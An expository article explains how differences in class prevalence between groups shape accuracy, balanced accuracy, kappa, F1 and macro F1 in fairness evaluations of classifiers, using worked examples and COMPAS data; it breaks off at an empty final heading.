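# Class imbalance and the reading of accuracy, AUROC and F1 in fairness evaluations of classifiers

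## Classes, groups and the counts behind the metrics

A fairness evaluation of a classifier checks whether a system that sorts people into categories works as well for one group of people as for another. Evaluators usually compute a performance metric separately for each group, such as women and men, and compare the results. Common choices are accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right; F1, which combines precision and recall for one of the labels; and AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks cases. Many evaluators read a difference between groups in one of these metrics as a sign that the classifier serves one group worse.

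Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than the other. For example, most borrowers repay their loans, and most people earn less than any high-income cut-off. The degree of imbalance usually varies between groups, and accuracy, F1 and AUROC respond to it in different ways. Two groups can therefore have different scores because their label frequencies differ, even when the classifier tells the labels apart equally well in both.

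### From a score to four counts

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative. Most classifiers first compute a score from data about the case, such as a borrower's income and credit history, and a higher score means that the positive label is more likely. They then label every case above a threshold positive and every other case negative. Lowering the threshold catches more of the cases that really are positive but also raises more false alarms.

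The "positive" class can be a bad outcome. In a cancer test it means cancer, and in many credit models it means default. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion, because the choice of label reverses the meaning of the errors. If positive means "will repay", a false positive gives a loan to an applicant the lender would rather have refused, whereas if it means "will default", a false positive denies a loan to a reliable applicant.

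The confusion matrix consists of four counts that compare the classifier's labels with the true ones. True positives (TP) are positive cases that the classifier labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are positive cases that it labels negative. False positives (FP) are negative cases that it labels positive, and true negatives (TN) are negative cases that it labels negative.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a confusion matrix for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the model classed 578 of 894 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women classed as low-risk, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one. The threshold is low because missing a cancer does more harm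 than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs.

Four quantities follow directly from these counts:

| Quantity | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ all cases | 434 of 894, or 49% |
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 414 of 434, or 95% |
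| False positive rate (FPR), equal to one minus specificity | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 164 of 460, or 36% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 414 of 578, or 72% |

The true positive rate is calculated only among people whose true label is positive, and the false positive rate only among people whose true label is negative, so neither depends on how many people of the other kind are in the data. Precision divides by everyone the classifier calls positive, which can include people with either true label. If a hospital saw ten times as many benign tumours of the same sort, ADNEX would still catch 95% of the cancers and raise a false alarm for 36% of the benign tumours, but with 1,640 false alarms and 414 true positives, precision would drop from 72% to about 20%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the true positive rate starts from an outcome that nobody knows at the time of prediction, while precision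 starts from the classification, which the doctor does have.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold. A calibrated score matches observed frequencies, so 30% of all cases with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive. ADNEX was poorly calibrated in the study, where the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities added up to. Calibration is separate from ranking, since dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would keep the patients in the same order but make the probabilities useless as estimates of risk.

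Evaluators comparing groups often require only the slightly weaker condition that a given score correspond to the same proportion of positives in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with risk scores in criminal justice, where white and black defendants with a score of 7 should reoffend at comparable rates.

### Class imbalance and group imbalance

A dataset about people can be imbalanced in two ways. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, measure them with separate ratios: the number of positive cases divided by the total, and the size of one group divided by the total. A dataset has class imbalance when the first ratio is far from one half, and group imbalance when the second is. The rarer label is called the minority class, and the smaller group is called the minority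 group. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, divide the data by both class and group, which gives four cells, the positives and negatives of group A and those of group B. The sizes of these cells determine both ratios and the prevalence within each group, which can't be calculated from the two ratios alone.

"Minority class" and "minority group" are easily confused, particularly because the two are correlated in some datasets. One of these is the German credit dataset, a standard fairness dataset described in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). It holds records of 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s. Bad credit risks are the minority class, with 300 cases, and customers aged 25 or under are the minority group, with 190. Bad risks make up 42.1% of the younger customers and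 27.2% of the older ones, but most bad risks, about 220 of the 300, are over 25.

In the Adult dataset, by contrast, the minority group has less than its share of the minority class. The dataset contains 48,842 American census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a quarter of the people do. Women make up a third of the records, but *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) reports 5.61 men for every woman in the high-income class, which makes women only about 15% of the high earners.

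Groups of similar size can still differ in prevalence. In KDD Census-Income, another census dataset in the survey, women are 52% of the people and men 48%, but 10.03% of the men have a high income, compared with 2.51% of the women. Collecting more records to equalize the numbers of men and women would not remove this fourfold difference.

### What evaluators infer from a gap

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, explain its purpose with a dataset of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every case in group A right and every case in group B wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, which hides its total failure on group B. Disaggregated evaluations have found serious problems in deployed systems. One study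 found that five commercial speech-recognition systems made many more errors on Black people's speech than on white people's. Another, Gender Shades, found that three commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall.

Evaluators now apply the method with many metrics. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) mentions accuracy, calibration, AUROC, recall and precision within subgroups, along with performance in the worst-off subgroup. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), evaluators take a difference in a metric across subgroups as evidence of a fairness violation. From here on, "gap" means such a difference between two groups.

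A performance gap between groups may come from differences in their data. Barocas and colleagues describe an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, which found that face-recognition systems missed more matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST's report noted that the cause might be a difference in how much time had passed between the two photographs of each person. Pfohl and colleagues argue that when the groups' data differ, even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform differently across them, because the best attainable value of a metric depends on the data. They still regard evaluation by group as critical, but they want evaluators to state their assumptions about how the groups differ before drawing conclusions from a gap.

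Equalized odds and predictive parity are two widely used criteria for comparing groups. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal precision. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an invented loan example that meets neither criterion. Of 60 people in an orange group, 40 would repay, and the model correctly predicts this for 28 of them. Of 40 people in a blue group, 20 would repay, and the model correctly predicts this for 8. The true positive rates are 0.70 for the orange group and 0.40 for the blue group, so a blue applicant who would repay is much less likely to get a loan than an orange one. The false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.20, and the precisions are 0.78 and 0.67.

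A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, showed how far the two criteria can come apart. The newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label, a violation of equalized odds. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same data, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and found the tool's precision roughly equal across the groups at the thresholds in dispute, while its error rates were far apart. Prevalence connects the two findings: 51% of the Black defendants reoffended within two years, against 39% of the white defendants. (Black defendants are also the larger group here, so a minority in the country need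 not be the minority group in a dataset.)

The connection is a matter of arithmetic. Write p for a group's prevalence. Its true positives are then proportional to p × TPR and its false positives to (1 − p) × FPR, so that

FP ÷ TP = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [FPR ÷ TPR].

Precision depends only on this ratio of false to true positives. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different prevalence, the ratio differs, and so does precision. A classifier that finds some positives and raises some false alarms therefore cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when prevalence differs. Chouldechova derives this result by rearranging the same identity.

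### A running example

The examples for each metric use an invented classifier applied to two groups of 1,000 people each. Prevalence is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Group A thus has 400 positive cases, of which the classifier finds 320, and 600 negative cases, of which it wrongly flags 60. The same steps give the counts for group B.

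| | Positive cases | Negative cases | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 600 | 320 | 80 | 60 | 540 |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |

The groups are the same size, so group imbalance cannot explain anything that follows. Their error rates are also the same, so the two rows differ only in prevalence.

This pattern arises under label shift, where groups differ in prevalence but cases with the same label look alike in every group. Pfohl and colleagues show that any model that does not use group membership then satisfies equalized odds, however well or poorly it performs. Real groups seldom fit this description exactly, but the example is useful because it isolates one cause.

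Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) used the same four counts as group B's in a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, and computed 22 metrics from them. When they changed the prevalence to 1% and held the true and false positive rates fixed, eleven of the metrics stayed the same and the other eleven changed.

This classifier satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, it flags 80% of people whose true label is positive and 10% of people whose true label is negative. But it fails predictive parity. True positives outnumber false positives by more than five to one in group A, while most of the people flagged in group B are false positives. Group membership therefore matters to anyone who receives a positive result, even though the classifier separates positive from negative cases equally well in both groups.

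## Accuracy and the majority-class baseline

Accuracy is (TP + TN) ÷ all cases. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of the three, including FAccT, a conference devoted largely to fairness. Some researchers also treat equal accuracy across groups as a fairness criterion. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) lists it among 34 fairness notions as "overall accuracy equality".

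### Accuracy as a weighted average

Positive cases make up a share p of a group, and the classifier gets a share of them right equal to its TPR. Negative cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and it gets a share of those right equal to its specificity. Adding the two gives

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × specificity.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the TPR and the specificity, and prevalence sets the weights. In the running example, group A's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.86, and group B's is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89. Group B's accuracy is three percentage points higher even though both groups have the same error rates.

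Accuracy can also be written as specificity + p × (TPR − specificity), so the effect of prevalence depends on which of the two rates is higher, as Grunau and Linn (2018) explain in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*. When specificity is higher, as in the running example, accuracy rises as positives get rarer. For the same two rates, Baygin and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 0.85 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.90 at 0.1%. When the TPR is higher, accuracy falls instead. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, has a TPR of 95% and a specificity of 64%, and its accuracy in the study was 79%. With ten times as many benign tumours of the same sort, it would be 67%. If the two rates are equal, prevalence does not affect accuracy.

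If two groups have the same TPR and specificity, the accuracy gap between them is the difference in prevalence multiplied by the difference between TPR and specificity. In the running example that is only 0.3 × 0.1, or three points, but it can be much larger. Grunau and Linn give the PSA blood test for prostate cancer a sensitivity (TPR) of 21% and a specificity of 91%. They take prevalence to be 40% at age 50 and 80% at age 70, which makes the test's accuracy 63% in the younger men and 35% in the older ones. This 28-point gap comes entirely from prevalence, because the calculation uses the same sensitivity and specificity at both ages, but an evaluator might conclude from it that the test works worse in older men.

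### The majority-class rule

The majority-class rule gives every member of a group the label that is more common in that group. Its accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p, and it uses no information about individuals. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (Vickers, Monti and colleagues, 2024) calls the accuracy a classifier can get by guessing "baseline credit". In its tests, random guessing scored 58% on one language task with two labels and 34% on another with three, so the same accuracy meant different things on different tasks. The same accuracy can also mean different things for different groups of people.

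In the running example, the baseline accuracy is 0.60 in group A and 0.90 in group B. In group A the classifier makes 140 errors, compared with 400 for the majority-class rule. In group B it makes 110 errors, 20 missed positives and 90 false alarms, which is more than the 100 made by a rule that predicts no positives. Group B still looks better served if one compares accuracies alone, because the classifier's accuracy is 0.89 there and 0.86 in group A.

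When positives are the minority, replacing the majority-class rule with a classifier adds one correct label for every true positive and removes one for every false positive. The classifier is therefore more accurate than the rule only if true positives outnumber false positives, that is, if its precision is above one half. At the running example's error rates, this requires a prevalence above one in nine, or about 11%, and group B's prevalence is just below that.

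A classifier that is less accurate than the majority-class baseline can still be useful, because accuracy gives missed positives and false alarms equal weight. If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as ADNEX's threshold implies, the classifier's errors in group B are as bad as 20 × 9 + 90 = 270 false alarms, while the majority-class rule's errors are as bad as 900.

When positives are rare, real classifiers are often about as accurate as the baseline. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that COMPAS was 65% accurate at predicting arrests for any crime, which had a base rate of 48%, and 89% accurate at predicting arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%. Predicting that no one would be arrested for violent crime would have been about as accurate. They also studied two datasets from another risk tool, in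 which few people had an estimated risk above 50%, so the most accurate label for almost everyone was "will not reoffend". Giving a statistical model ten more risk factors barely changed its accuracy, though the model became better at ranking people by risk.

### Accuracy by race in COMPAS

Accuracy was also part of the dispute over whether COMPAS was biased. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), one of Northpointe's main criticisms was that ProPublica had not reported accuracy by race, which was similar for Black and white defendants.

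Several published "accuracy" figures for COMPAS measure something else. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives a "predictive accuracy" of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, but these are concordance scores, which measure how often COMPAS ranks a pair of defendants correctly. Islam and colleagues give accuracies of 69% and 67%, the same as the concordance scores that ProPublica quotes from Northpointe's study.

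The share of correct labels is calculated from counts by ProPublica, which treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table also shows the result after Barenstein corrected an error in the data.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% | 42.8% | 30.2% |
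| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 68.9% |
| Majority-class baseline | 51.4% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy minus baseline (points) | 12.4 | 6.4 | 5.2 | −0.9 |

In the original data, COMPAS's accuracy differs by three percentage points between Black and white defendants, while the majority-class baseline differs by nine. The majority-class rule would predict that every Black defendant will reoffend and that no white defendant will. COMPAS is slightly more accurate for white defendants, but it improves on the rule by about twice as much for Black defendants.

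Correcting the error that Barenstein found shows how prevalence affects a real accuracy gap. ProPublica included some people it had followed for less than two years, but only if they had already reoffended. This added 998 reoffenders to the full dataset and no non-reoffenders. Removing these 998 people leaves each group's specificity unchanged and its TPR almost unchanged, but the accuracy gap grows from 3.2 points to 6.5.

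The gap widens because accuracy falls for Black defendants and rises for white defendants, although the remaining defendants' scores are unchanged. For Black defendants, COMPAS has a higher TPR (72%) than specificity (55%), so having fewer reoffenders in the data lowers its accuracy. For white defendants, its TPR (about 52%) is lower than its specificity (77%), so having fewer reoffenders raises its accuracy. Even so, in the corrected data COMPAS is slightly less accurate for white defendants than predicting that none of them will reoffend.

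### Adjusting for the baseline

Evaluators can adjust for unequal baselines by subtracting the baseline from accuracy, or by using Cohen's kappa, balanced accuracy or Youden's J. The table compares these measures for the running example and the corrected COMPAS data.

| | Group A | Group B | COMPAS, Black | COMPAS, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy minus baseline | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
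| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

In the running example, subtracting the majority-class baseline from accuracy makes the result depend more on prevalence. When positives are the minority, the difference is p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR, which here equals 0.9p − 0.1. Accuracy itself is 0.9 − 0.1p, so the adjusted figure changes nine times as fast with prevalence. A three-point gap in favour of group B becomes a 27-point gap in favour of group A, although the classifier has the same error rates in both groups. The subtraction is still useful for checking whether a classifier makes fewer errors than always predicting the majority class would.

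Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the accuracy the classifier would have if it assigned the same number of positive labels at random. In group B, 10% of people are positive and the classifier flags 17%, so random labels would be right in 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 76.4% of cases. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) ÷ 0.236, or 0.53, compared with 0.71 in group A. Baygin and colleagues found that, at these error rates, kappa drops from 0.70 at 50% prevalence to 0.014 at 0.1%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also object that kappa measures how consistently two annotators label the same items, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

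Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the specificity, and Youden's J is their sum minus one. Neither formula contains prevalence, so both measures are the same in groups A and B. Each can be computed from the other, since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. J also equals TPR − FPR. A rule that flags people at random flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so its J is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The majority-class rule gets the same scores at any prevalence.

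Vickers and colleagues, who call J "informedness", interpret it as the share of cases in which a classifier does better than guessing. They simulated a model that gave the correct answer half the time and guessed the rest of the time. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was about 75% and its J about 0.5.

Balanced accuracy can favor a classifier that makes more errors. Collot and colleagues compared two automated judges that check a language model's responses for policy violations, using 1,000 responses of which 83 were violations. One judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the other caught 47 and raised 69. The first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) but lower accuracy (0.85 against 0.90), because it makes 48 more errors. Collot and colleagues prefer it because they want to compare how often different models violate the policy, and a judge with higher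 balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference in violation rates.

For other purposes that preference is harder to justify. Balanced accuracy divides missed positives by the number of positives and false alarms by the number of negatives, so one missed violation in this example counts as much as 11 false alarms. In general, one missed positive counts as much as (1 − p) ÷ p false alarms, which is 1.5 in group A and 9 in group B. Comparing the two groups on balanced accuracy therefore treats a missed positive, relative to a false alarm, as six times as serious in group B as in group A. It is hard to see why the harm to a person should depend on how many others in the group are positive.

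Two groups can also have the same balanced accuracy but different rates of each kind of error. In the corrected COMPAS data, balanced accuracy is 0.64 for both Black and white defendants. Yet among defendants who reoffend, white defendants are much more likely to get a low-risk label, and among those who do not, Black defendants are much more likely to get a high-risk one.

### When accuracy is the right measure

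The main argument for accuracy is that it measures how often people get the right result. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, argues that patients care most about this, and that sensitivity and specificity matter because they contribute to it. A test's accuracy depends on both unless everyone in the population is positive, in which case it equals sensitivity, or everyone is negative, in which case it equals specificity.

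Flores and colleagues put the case in terms of costs. They assign a cost of c to each false positive and 1 − c to each missed positive, and define regret as the average cost per case. If both errors are equally bad, c is one half, regret is half the error rate, and

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

Under that condition, the more accurate classifier also does less harm on average. Gaps in accuracy also tend to be statistically more stable than gaps in other metrics, which is a practical advantage.

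Flores and colleagues think the condition rarely holds. In criminal sentencing, it would mean that wrongful imprisonment is exactly as bad as wrongful release, which most legal and ethical systems reject. Flores and colleagues also require prevalence to stay the same between testing and use.

Grunau and Linn's example of an exercise test for heart disease shows why this second requirement matters. The test was 71% accurate in a study of 350 patients, 65% of whom had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would be about 89% among patients with a 5% chance of having the disease and 63% among those with a 90% chance, so the study's figure is wrong for both kinds of patient. Balancing a test set so that half of each group is positive creates the same mismatch, because accuracy then equals balanced accuracy and no longer gives the error rate in the population served.

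If both conditions hold, the three-point gap in the running example is a real difference in people's experience. The classifier mislabels 140 of every 1,000 people in group A and 110 of every 1,000 in group B. Prevalence explains the difference, but 30 more people per 1,000 still get the wrong label in group A than in group B.

Equal accuracy means that members of both groups are equally likely to be mislabelled. The kinds of error can still differ between the groups, and the classifier may fail to find the positives in one or both. Suppose half of one group is positive and the classifier has a TPR and a specificity of 0.90 there. In a second group, 10% are positive and the classifier flags no one. Its accuracy is 0.90 in both groups, but it finds 90% of the positives in the first and none in the second.

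## F1 and macro F1

A classifier that flags no one can have an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 is zero, because F1 gives credit only for true positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, usually the positive one. A harmonic mean is an average that lies closer to the smaller of two numbers, so a high F1 needs both precision and recall to be fairly high. In counts,

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN).

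### How prevalence enters

In a group with prevalence p, true positives make up p × TPR of all cases, missed positives p × (1 − TPR) and false positives (1 − p) × FPR. Substituting these and dividing through by p gives

F1 = 2 × TPR ÷ [1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − p) ÷ p].

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, derives an equivalent formula. Prevalence appears only in the last term, which is the number of false positives for each positive case. Recall is the TPR and does not contain p, so the whole effect of prevalence on F1 comes through precision:

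precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

In the running example, group A has 0.15 false positives per positive case and group B has 0.90. The table shows the resulting metrics, including macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| F1, positive class | 0.82 | 0.59 |
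| F1, negative class | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| F1 of calling everyone positive | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Accuracy is three points higher in group B, but F1 is 23 points higher and macro F1 nine points higher in group A. Baygin and colleagues found that, at the same error rates, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016 and precision from 0.889 to 0.008 as prevalence drops from 50% to 0.1%.

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, prove that F1 at a fixed threshold rises with the share of positives in the test set. They trained an anomaly detector on the normal cases in KDD Cup, a standard dataset of network traffic. With a conventional split into training and test data, its F1 was 0.10. They then moved the unused anomalies from the training data into the test set and set the threshold on that test set. F1 rose to 0.76, and testing on fewer normal cases raised it to 0.94.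 The detector ranked cases about equally well throughout. By F1, KDD Cup went from seeming the hardest of three datasets to seeming the easiest. Likewise, when prevalence differs between two groups of people, their F1 scores do not show which group is harder to classify.

Setting a separate threshold for each group does not stop F1 from depending on prevalence. If the classifier flags as many people in a group as there are positives, false positives and missed positives are equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. Fourure and colleagues show that F1 still rises with prevalence in that case, and by more than it does at a fixed threshold.

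### The score for calling everyone positive

The useful baseline for F1 is classifying everyone as positive. This gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of positives in the group, so F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is 0.57 in group A and 0.18 in group B. Flagging a random share of people gives a lower F1 on average.

The classifier beats this baseline by 0.25 in group A and by 0.41 in group B. Subtracting the baseline therefore moves the lead from group A to group B, whereas for accuracy it moved the lead from group B to group A.

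In ProPublica's original data, COMPAS has a slightly lower F1 for predicting reoffending than a baseline that labels every defendant a future reoffender. COMPAS scores 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.55 for white defendants, and the baseline scores 0.68 and 0.56. COMPAS is clearly better than guessing, with a Youden's J between 0.25 and 0.30 in both groups, but F1 does not count the 990 Black and 1,139 white defendants it correctly labelled low-risk.

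### True negatives and the choice of label

Those defendants are true negatives, which the formula for F1 leaves out. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has 90 true positives, 10 missed positives and 10 false positives. Its F1 is 0.90 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000. In the first case the classifier flags all ten negative cases, and in the second it flags ten out of 10,010. If these were two groups of people, their F1 scores would be equal, but a person in the negative class would be certain to be flagged in one group and would have about a one in a thousand chance of it in the other.

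F1 does not include true negatives, but it still depends on prevalence. When the FPR stays fixed, adding negative cases adds false positives as well as true negatives, and the false positives lower F1.

Leaving out true negatives also makes F1 depend on which label counts as positive. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with 40 true positives, 10 missed positives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives has an F1 of 0.727. Swapping the labels raises its F1 to 0.984.

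In a fairness evaluation, changing which class is treated as positive can reverse the F1 gap between groups, even though the labels and the people stay the same. COMPAS's F1 for predicting that a defendant will reoffend is 12 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its F1 for predicting that a defendant will not reoffend is 14 points lower for Black defendants, at 0.60 compared with 0.74.

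### What equal F1 would require

Suppose an evaluator wants F1 to be 0.82 in both groups of the running example, with the TPR still at 0.80. Group B then needs the same rate of 0.15 false positives per positive case as group A. Because group B has nine negative members for every positive one, its FPR would have to fall from 10% to about 1.7%, which means 15 false positives instead of 90. Even if the classifier found all 100 positives in group B, its F1 there would be only 0.69 at an FPR of 10%. Flagging 60% of group A's negative members would also close the gap, but by making group A worse off.

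When the TPR is the same in both groups, equal F1 means equal precision, and the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds applies directly. Chouldechova writes the relationship as

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR.

For a given precision and TPR, the FPR is proportional to the odds of being positive, p ÷ (1 − p). These odds are six times as high in group A as in group B, which is why an FPR of 10% in group A corresponds to 1.7% in group B. In the COMPAS data, equal precision and equal TPRs would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio is 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also has a higher TPR for Black defendants.

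Two groups can have the same F1 but different precision if their TPRs differ. But when prevalence differs between the groups, equal F1 and equalized odds cannot both hold unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, before any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, positive people have the same average score in both groups, and so do negative people. Call the average score y for positive people and x for negative people. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, so

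(1 − p) × x + p × y = p.

For the prevalences in the running example, this gives 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 in group A and 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 in group B. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score is perfect. When prevalence differs, an imperfect score must fail at least one of the conditions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates such a score for two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. The underlying signal separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, and the score is the probability computed from that signal and the group's prevalence. The score is calibrated in both groups, but their error rates differ at every threshold. The running example has the opposite pattern, with equal error rates and unequal precision. Neither pattern shows that the classes are harder to tell apart in one group.

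### Precision at a common prevalence

An evaluator can remove the effect of prevalence from a comparison by using the same value of p in the formulas for both groups. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls this "prevalence calibration" when the chosen value makes all classes equally common. At a prevalence of 50%, precision is 0.89 and F1 is 0.84 in both groups of the running example.

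Adjusting for prevalence can also reveal a difference in precision. COMPAS's actual precision is 0.63 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. At a common prevalence of 50%, it would be 0.62 and 0.69, so the order reverses. Seven points of the 12-point F1 gap would remain, because COMPAS has a higher TPR and a higher FPR for Black defendants.

The same formula corrects precision measured on an artificially balanced test set. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) uses data balanced between patients with and without type 2 diabetes, and notes that its precision may be optimistic because only about 11.6% of people in the United States have the disease. At the running example's error rates, precision would be 0.89 on balanced data and 0.51 at that prevalence.

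These calculations assume that the TPR and FPR stay the same when prevalence changes. Opitz points out that, under this assumption, recall for each class is enough to estimate precision in a new population, while precision from the old population does not apply to the new one. Adjusted precision is useful for comparing how a classifier treats two groups, but it is not the precision that either group experiences.

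### Macro F1

Researchers often choose macro F1 because their classes are unequal in size. Opitz examined 42 papers describing shared tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro F1 was the most common metric. Only ten of the papers gave a formula for their metric, and about three-quarters of all the papers either gave no reason for choosing it or used a stock phrase, such as calling it standard.

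The missing formulas matter because "macro F1" has two definitions. The more common one is the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. The other is the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall across classes. In the running example, both give 0.85 for group A, but for group B the first gives 0.76 and the second 0.78. Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5, and describes a team that developed its system using one definition before learning that the organizers were using the other.

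Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by the size of the class. Micro F1 pools the counts across classes and equals accuracy when every case has one label. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, both are 0.89, while macro F1 is 0.71. The rarest class, with 50 of the 1,000 cases, has an F1 of only 0.44, which lowers macro F1 but barely affects the other two.

Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, but it still depends on how common each class is. Each class's F1 depends on its precision, which depends on how common the other classes are. Making one class more frequent therefore changes the other classes' scores, even if the classifier treats its members the same way. Some of the papers in Opitz's survey justify macro F1 by saying that it gives all classes equal weight. Average recall does not depend on class frequencies in this way, and with two classes it is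 the same as balanced accuracy.

In the running example, ten more missed positives in group A would lower macro F1 by 1.1 points, and ten more false alarms would lower it by 1.0. In group B, the losses would be 3.0 and 1.4 points. A missed positive thus counts about as much as a false alarm in group A and more than twice as much in group B. Macro F1 therefore lies between accuracy, which counts the two errors equally, and balanced accuracy, which gives missed positives even more weight.

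Classifiers with equal macro F1 scores can also differ greatly in their performance on individual classes. Opitz reanalyzed a SemEval task on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Two of the systems had a macro F1 of 66.0%, but one had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67% for the three classes, and the other had 88%, 51% and 65%.

### Why one study found macro F1 robust to prevalence

Vickers and colleagues, by contrast, found that in their simulation of a two-class task, macro F1 did not change as one class became more common. The simulated model gives the correct label with a fixed probability k and otherwise guesses, choosing each label as often as it occurs in the data.

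This model flags the same share of people as are positive, p, so its precision and recall are equal. Its F1 is k + (1 − k) × p for the positive class and k + (1 − k) × (1 − p) for the negative class. Macro F1 is the average of the two, (1 + k) ÷ 2, which does not depend on p.

The model's error rates depend on prevalence. With k at one half, its TPR falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and its FPR from 0.20 to 0.05 when the share of people who are positive falls from 40% to 10%. Opitz instead holds the error rates fixed and lets the share of people flagged vary. Both results are correct under their own assumptions.

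In a fairness evaluation, Opitz's assumption fits groups that differ only by label shift and share one threshold. Vickers and colleagues' assumption fits a classifier that flags more people in groups where positives are more common. COMPAS is closer to the second case, since it labels 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants medium or high risk. Its macro F1 is 0.63 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so an evaluator who looked only at macro F1 would miss that the FPR is nearly twice as high for Black defendants.

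### Choosing a judge by F1

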